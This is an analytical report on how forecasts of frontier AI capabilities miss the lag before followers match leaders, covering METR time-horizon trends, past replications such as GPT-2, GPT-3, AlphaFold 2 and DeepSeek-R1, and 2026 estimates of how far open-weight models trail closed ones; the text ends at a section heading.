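# What AI forecasts centred on frontier labs miss: distillation, weight theft, fine-tuning, scaffolding and efficient followers

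## What do frontier-centred forecasts predict, and what can they miss?

An AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of when they will first do a particular thing. Most well-known forecasts concern the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. A few well-funded companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. Forecasters measure how fast those companies' best models have improved and project that trend forward. The 2020 report Bio Anchors, the 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* are all frontier-centred, to differing degrees.

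But other companies, governments, academics, hobbyists and criminals later acquire the leading laboratories' capabilities, either by training their own models or by using someone else's. A follower is anyone who reaches a capability after the laboratory that first showed it, and the lag is the time in between.

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text or carries out tasks well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If a developer's methods need half the compute that 2024 methods did for the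 same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, and a withheld model stays inside the company or goes to selected customers. Developers can also build on a finished model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, targeted set of data or tasks, and distillation uses its outputs to train another, usually weaker, model. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks on its work without changing the weights.

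### METR's trend line

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, produces the frontier trend that forecasters now use most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the hardest take many hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

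Each model then tried each task about eight times inside a scaffold, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β are fitted for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. So a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks where t = h, and h is called its 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can run unattended.

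The forecast comes from a further fit, of the logarithm of the horizon against release date, in which the points lay close to a straight line and the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extended that line and got a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The pace has since picked up. In a January revision with 228 tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time in those results is roughly 3.6 months, and the best public models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

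In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the leading model's time horizon at the end of the year. Starting from the longest horizon at the time, about five hours, and applying the long-run doubling time gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and settled on 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) was already calling the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Both the forecast and its error concern only the best model in the world.

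METR has a good reason to fit its trend line only to the best models. A small, cheap model from 2025 might have the same time horizon as a leading model from 2023, and including it would flatten the trend without showing how far the best models had come. For the January revision, METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models and left out some of the others because they were so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend. METR sometimes tests followers' models. The log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen models and Kimi K2 Thinking, all Chinese and open-weight, though METR warns there against treating its results as a complete record.

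The slope of METR's line therefore contains no information about how far others lag behind the leaders. It would be the same whether everybody had the leader's capability within a month or nobody else had it for five years. People still use the line when their question is about somebody other than the leaders. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on whether companies will write their own software with coding agents and stop buying it, does so carefully. It extends the line to horizons of a workday, a week, a month and a year, and then states that such a trend cannot show when buyers will leave their vendors.

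Testing followers' models on the same tasks gives only a rough measure of how far they lag. A METR (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of two is more than four months of frontier progress, so the error on a single model can be as large as the lag itself. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to fail the same tasks. Ratios of horizons also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A follower at 3 minutes is therefore much closer to a leader at 30 minutes than a follower at 30 minutes is to a leader at five hours,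 although the ratio is ten in both cases. It is safer to measure the lag as the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower matching it.

### Three errors

For any particular actor, the date that matters is a sum:

date for an actor = frontier date + lag

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model able to carry out a month-long software project will first exist in January 2028, and that a rival company will match it 18 months later, in July 2029. The first model arrives in January 2028 as predicted, but the rival matches it after six months, in July 2028. Anyone who checks only the frontier date will judge the forecast correct, but a government that planned for the rival to catch up in July 2029 will be a year late.

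Now suppose the forecaster also had the lag right, but the rival publishes its weights. On that day, the capability becomes available to anyone with the hardware to run the model. The forecast got both dates right but missed thousands of actors who would have access.

Keeping these errors separate is useful because they can offset each other. A forecaster who underestimates how fast the frontier moves and overestimates how fast followers catch up may still get a follower's date right by luck. When a laboratory withholds a model, the frontier has two dates, one when the model first exists inside the company and one when it is released publicly. METR's public trend uses release dates. If a laboratory withholds a model for six months and a rival matches it four months after release, the lag is four months counted from release and ten months counted from the model's first existence.

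### How capability can spread while the leader stays ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows why capabilities can spread quickly without the leaders losing their lead. In its model, a developer invests i dollars. Hardware determines the compute budget this buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance that budget yields, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). As chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms improve, performance rises at every level of investment.

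As AI training becomes more efficient, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same efficiency gains also raise the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large investor is the first to reach some "Capability X". A mid-sized company reaches it after the next efficiency improvement, and an individual reaches it one improvement later. By then, the large investor has long since moved on to something better.

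If the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches that level roughly log R / log g years later. Pilz and colleagues cite a halving of the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, and a doubling of hardware price performance every two years. Together these make g about 3.6, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about 1.8 years.

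Actual followers do far better than that. Many Chinese and open-model companies have around a tenth of the leaders' compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Yet the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The comparison is loose because image recognition is a poor stand-in for language models, a company's total compute differs from the compute it uses for one training run, and benchmarks may overstate followers' abilities. Still, a discrepancy of more than a year suggests that followers benefit from more than cheaper compute.

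Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors spend a constant amount, benefit equally from better methods, and can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and have stopped publishing their best methods, which lengthens the lag. Some developers release their weights, many sell access to their models, and spies may steal models, all of which shorten it. The lead also shrinks wherever performance hits a ceiling, because once a model reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, more spending barely improves it and everyone else catches up.

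Epoch AI tests claims that followers will close the gap by asking whether a technique helps followers more than leaders. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. By this test, Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising route for followers but doubts that it makes up for the whole difference.

### When watching the frontier is enough

The best argument for a frontier-centred forecast is that nobody can copy, steal or adapt a capability that does not exist yet, so the date the leader reaches it is the earliest possible date for everybody else. Someone who wants to know when a new danger or benefit could first appear, or by when a test for it must be ready, should watch the leaders, and how far others lag behind hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues conclude from this that oversight of the largest investors can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time.

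There is an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues point out that similar biological tools could help someone make a weapon. A forecaster who follows only the biggest training runs could miss such a model. (As it happens, a leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, built AlphaFold.)

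The floor is much less useful when the harm or benefit depends on many people having the capability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. For Firefox users, when a laboratory could first do this matters less than when any criminal with $1,000 could. Similarly, withholding a dangerous model for a year gives others a year to repair their software only if no follower matches the model sooner. Whether export controls on chips work, and how long a leader can charge high prices, also depend on who the followers are and how far behind they are.

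Five pathways, apart from a developer's own decision to release its weights, can shorten the lag or increase the number of actors. Through distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which takes far less compute than developing the same skills from scratch. Through weight theft, an intruder or an insider copies the weights and gets the whole model without having to train it. Through fine-tuning, someone who could never have trained a frontier model adapts a finished one to a purpose its developer neglected or forbade. Through scaffolding, users get more out of a model than it showed at release, without any further training. Efficient followers reach an old level of performance with less compute, using methods that they invent, read about or learn from people who change employers. Anthropic evidently takes this last pathway seriously. When METR examined how far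 AI was speeding up research there, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

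## How quickly have rivals matched past breakthroughs?

Followers took from a few months to two years to match, or nearly match, five of the best-known AI advances of 2019 to 2024. The delay depended mostly on how much compute a copy needed and whether anyone with that much compute was trying to make one.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a paper on the method but, fearing misuse, withheld the largest version along with its training code and data. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately and larger ones in May and August, studying the risks between releases. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this policy as staged release. OpenAI released the full model in November.

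Others had rebuilt GPT-2 by then. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this type of model, had trained one of the same size by early June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimated that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of personal money. Google lent the chips for free through a research programme, and the training run took about a week. OpenAI's paper didn't explain how the texts were fed into the model, so Leahy guessed. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to, but in the end kept them private.

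A team at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the model. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling led the work. They took the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, changed its training objective, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the compute at about $50,000, and their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets. They had asked GPT-2's developers for details several times, without success.

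OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) mentions conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, when nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Some developers of similar models had also deliberately adopted staged release. So the public waited partly because groups that could have released such a model sooner chose not to. When OpenAI released the full model, it conceded in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

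GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and copying it took more chips than any student could borrow. OpenAI described the architecture and training settings but kept the weights and sold access to the model. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traces what followed in nine case studies. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but published nothing about it for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the original. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's standard for equal performance. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access.

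OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, cost much less than the original. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. When all the compute is counted, including experiments and failed attempts, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. Better chips explain a large part of the difference, because Meta's could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used.

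Even so, compute was the biggest obstacle, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train models at that scale. More of one could to some extent make up for less of the other. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough. EleutherAI, a research collective, made the only other explicit attempt that Cottier found, but it fell short, producing a 20-billion-parameter model.

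DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge that scaling up language models would work so well and so predictably, which they learned from GPT-3. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to make the discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Many of Cottier's estimates are similarly uncertain, spanning a factor of ten, and all the cases concern one kind of model in a two-year period.

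### AlphaFold 2

At the end of 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind gave a talk at the contest's conference but released neither code nor a paper. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington set out to reproduce the result from the talk alone.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five changes to earlier methods that DeepMind described in the talk. These included starting from the raw sequences of related proteins, passing information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein, and adjusting all the parts of AlphaFold 2 together by training on the final 3D structure. Baek and colleagues did not know how DeepMind had connected these pieces, so they tried many arrangements.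 Their best one processed the 3D coordinates in a third track, at the same time as the sequence and distance-map tracks. Their paper on the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI read the scores off a chart in the paper and got 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 on a measure of how closely predicted shapes fit the real ones. It estimated training compute at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2. The AlphaFold 2 figure is about thirty times the one that Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold, but a hundredth of GPT-3's. Baek and colleagues suspected that limited hardware explained part of the gap in accuracy. The team was already experienced, as Baker's group had come second in the contest.

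The weaker system was good enough for many biologists. It could predict a protein's backbone in about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card, whereas DeepMind had reported using several processors for days. More than 140 research teams downloaded it soon after its release, according to UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* (2021).

Whether a follower has caught up can depend on the test, as was later the case with AlphaFold 3. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, written by the developers of an open rival, found the two models comparable in accuracy. But on one test set, only 43% of Boltz-1's best predictions were physically plausible, against about 58% of AlphaFold 3's. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found AlphaFold 3 generally ahead on the harder problem of predicting how immune proteins bind their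 targets.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test scores but did not disclose the model's size, data, compute or training method. The first open-weight model to match it was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 16 months later, according to Epoch AI research led by Cottier and reported by TIME in 2024. Meta probably used more compute than OpenAI did. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Andy Matuschak's notes *LLaMa* (2024), whereas the usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵.

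Closed rivals matched GPT-4 sooner than open ones did. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of GPT-4 in March 2024 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, so the first match took at most a year. The remaining months before an open model matched GPT-4 are better understood as a wait for a company that could pay for such a model and was willing to give it away.

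A single test would have given a much shorter lag. Llama 3.1's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, beat the original GPT-4 by more than five percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but nobody would have called it GPT-4's equal. The lag is longer, about 23 months, if it is counted from the end of GPT-4's training, seven months before OpenAI released the model.

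### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI showed that results improved both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, but it kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

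Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. R1 matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, and the answers grew longer during training. The newsletter post *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* suggests that this would not have worked on older base models, whose training data included too few questions and instructions. DeepSeek could copy the technique quickly because it already had a strong model to apply it to.

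R1 still trailed o1-preview on broader tests. It scored lower on WeirdML and was 12 points behind on a composite of benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An updated version closed the gap on the composite in May 2025, a lag of eight and a half months.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and o1 perhaps 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 estimate is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. Some people also doubted DeepSeek's figure, because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute as R1's base model but performed much worse. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025), Epoch AI found the figure believable because the base model had architectural improvements that Llama lacked.

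The $5.6 million that the press widely quoted as the cost of R1 covers only the final training run of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at a rental rate of $2 each. The figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the step from V3 to R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that step at $294,000 on 512 chips, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* (2025) reported.

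The experiments left out of DeepSeek's figure probably cost more than the final run. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and about a tenth of that went to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Cottier's totals for GPT-3 and OPT-175B are about four times the cost of the final run. If DeepSeek's total was between four and ten times the $5.6 million cost of its final run, the compute behind V3 cost $20 million to $60 million. That is still cheap, but $5.6 million would not have been enough for a rival to do the same.

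### Do gaps open and close in cycles?

SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models widens and narrows in cycles, which would explain this history. A leading laboratory finds a new technique, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Rivals work out what it did, with some help from distillation, and the gap closes until someone finds the next technique.

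Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agentic (from 2025). Because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models, they test each era's models on benchmarks from that era, scale the scores so that the best result is 100, and average them. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match each era's first closed model. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months, counting from March 2023. (GPT-4 came out the same month, so starting from it would hardly change the figure.) The updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. They conclude that the lag halves with each era.

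The cycle fits some of the cases well. AlphaFold 2 and o1 both introduced a technique that others then reconstructed. Independent measurements also show the gap narrowing abruptly when R1 arrived. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, finds that the lag of the best open-weight models peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release.

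The halving is much less convincing. It rests on only three data points, and the last depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own composite, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, only about 30% less than the 8.5 months of the previous era. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) looked at much the same history in February and saw no acceleration. He put the gap at a steady six months or so and expected it to stay between six and nine.

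In earlier cases, too, the time rivals took to match a breakthrough did not shrink steadily. The table gives two lags for each advance, because the first follower to match it was often not the one that made it widely available.

| Advance | First known match | First match with weights available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | about 4 months, judging by size alone | 6 months |
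| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 7 months | 23 months, on application |
| AlphaFold 2 (end of 2020) | about 7 months, not quite equal | about 7 months, not quite equal |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | at most 12 months | 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | about 2 weeks, by hearsay | 4 months on some tests, 8.5 on a broader set |

Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 sooner than they matched GPT-3 or GPT-4, even though the first two are among the oldest cases. The cost of a copy explains this better than the date of the breakthrough. Reproducing GPT-2 took $50,000 of compute, and RoseTTAFold, the counterpart to AlphaFold 2, took 64 chips for four weeks, while matching GPT-3 and GPT-4 required training runs that few organisations could pay for. R1 fits the pattern despite being a large model, because DeepSeek already had V3 and adding the new technique cost less than $300,000. If that is right,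 followers should catch up quickly when the next advance is a cheap addition to models they already have, and slowly when it requires a much larger training run.

### What sped followers up

Often the most useful thing rivals learned from a leader was that something worked, which no leader can keep secret while selling the product. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up its followers, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it.

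Published training details helped followers only modestly. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8% of the compute cost of replicating it, and saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of free training software delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, so secrecy about methods seems to hold back small groups more than large ones. GPT-4 was released with the least published detail of the five and had one of the longest waits for an open-weight match, but it was also very expensive to copy, so this case alone cannot show how much secrecy contributed to the wait.

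The evidence on movement of staff is mostly anecdotal. Former OpenAI employees who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic, whose model was among the first to pass GPT-4. Epoch AI's Anson Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the o1 technique within about two weeks of its announcement (the hearsay in the table). Lambert says people in Silicon Valley go home and chat with friends at other companies about the latest technical secrets. If so, the leading American labs probably learn from each other faster than anyone further away, and the lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to the lag between those labs.

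If followers learn what works from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments of their own and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Epoch AI checked this with figures that two Chinese companies disclosed before going public. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and both spent most of their research compute on other work.

Rivals copied GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 without relying on the leader's outputs. Once companies began selling access to their best models, rivals could use those models' outputs to catch up faster, though how much this helped in building R1 is disputed.

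### Missing cases

These lags come only from known cases, and secret matches make followers look slower than they were. No one had publicly released a copy of the full GPT-2 until the Brown team did in August 2019, although OpenAI already knew of more than five copies. Anyone tracking GPT-3's rivals through published papers would have missed Gopher for a year.

Failed attempts have the opposite effect. EleutherAI's shortfall is on record because the group worked in the open, but a company that spent a few million dollars and gave up would have had little reason to announce it. Cottier found one success and one failure among explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, so two or three hidden failures would lower the success rate from one in two to one in four or five.

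Average lags tend to leave out advances that no one has matched yet, because their final lags are unknown. Suppose rivals match one advance after four months and another after eight, but still haven't matched a third after 20. The average for the two matched advances is six months, but the true average for all three is already more than ten and still rising. A forecaster estimating a typical lag should record the third as "at least 20 months".

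## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models today?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the closed frontier on a general index of capability. Other estimates from the past 14 months range from three to ten months. Much of that spread arises because researchers tested different skills and converted test scores into months in different ways.

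### Turning scores into months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a benchmark score, say 50%, and compare the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several such thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to cross some of the same ones. For those shared thresholds, the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

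Those 4.3 months can be the lag for either September 2024 or January 2025. The forward-looking lag for September is the time until an open-weight model matched the best closed model available that month. The backward-looking lag for January is the time since a closed model first performed as well as that month's best open-weight model. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs today's forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model catches up, so all current estimates are backward-looking.

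An open-weight model's lag can differ a lot depending on which closed model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, about 16 months after GPT-4's release, but by then it was well ahead of GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first closed model to reach Llama's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis had come out only 71 days before Llama.

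Studies that also count the lower thresholds a model crosses will therefore report longer lags than studies that count only its highest score. The 17-benchmark comparison that found the smallest gap around R1's release does include lower thresholds, usually spaced 5 percentage points apart, though it counts the same pair of models only once per benchmark. One of its data points for Kimi K2.5 is a lag of about ten months, although K2.5 was closer to the frontier than that at its best. The method also requires scores for open and closed models on the same benchmark, and these are often missing. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge, for each threshold, whether some untested model would probably have crossed it first. They then reinstated some thresholds where they thought Opus had been too strict, which left about 110 data points.

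The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the missing results by putting models on a common scale. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. An open-weight model's lag is then the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored 150.0, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5.1, released in the next three months, did better. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, its lag would have been more than eight months.

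Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is consistent with anything from that eight-month lag to no lag. The lag is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts many models' scores in the same direction. But whenever the top score doesn't rise for a few months, even a small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months.

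The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a government body that tests AI models, works from individual questions. It borrows a method from item response theory, which psychologists use to grade exams. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

p(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the same function as in METR's formula for time horizons. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties at once to a table of right and wrong answers, then stretches the abilities onto a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 results GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

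This model gives each AI a single ability score, θ. If an AI is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, its θ falls somewhere in between, at a point that depends on how many questions of each kind the testers included and how they weighted them.

### The estimates so far

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. These figures don't show that the gap grew, because the ECI scale has evidently changed. In October, Epoch AI likened 7 points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the May data.

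In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does from its compiled code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months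 older. UK AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few such networks.

In UK AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The gap in hacking skills had therefore narrowed by mid-2026, but GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed six to seven months behind on a version of ECI for hacking skills. That would fit a gap that widens after each breakthrough, though the two organisations used different tests.

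| Published | Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI) | 4 months |
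| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 3 months |

Some of these lags differ more than the capability results behind them. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about equal to GPT-5, and Epoch AI scored K2.6, released four days earlier, 1.6 points above GPT-5. Because the frontier hardly moved in the autumn of 2025, that small difference puts V4 Pro eight months behind and K2.6 five.

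### Public and private tests

Questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train on similar problems to raise their scores. The 17-benchmark comparison found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to six months on nine public tests but by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

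Closed developers also train for benchmarks, but the 17-benchmark comparison speculates that they do so less than open-weight developers, because they have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. If so, the lag on real work is probably longer than even private tests suggest, though private tests have problems of their own.

Two problems with private tests can make open-weight models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the open-weight model from another company that promises to store nothing. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on two of the tests, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath and the makers of the ARC-AGI tests have to send their questions to the developers' services.

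However, bad hosting can't explain the eight-month lag that CAISI found. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro, ran it on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

### Objections to CAISI's method

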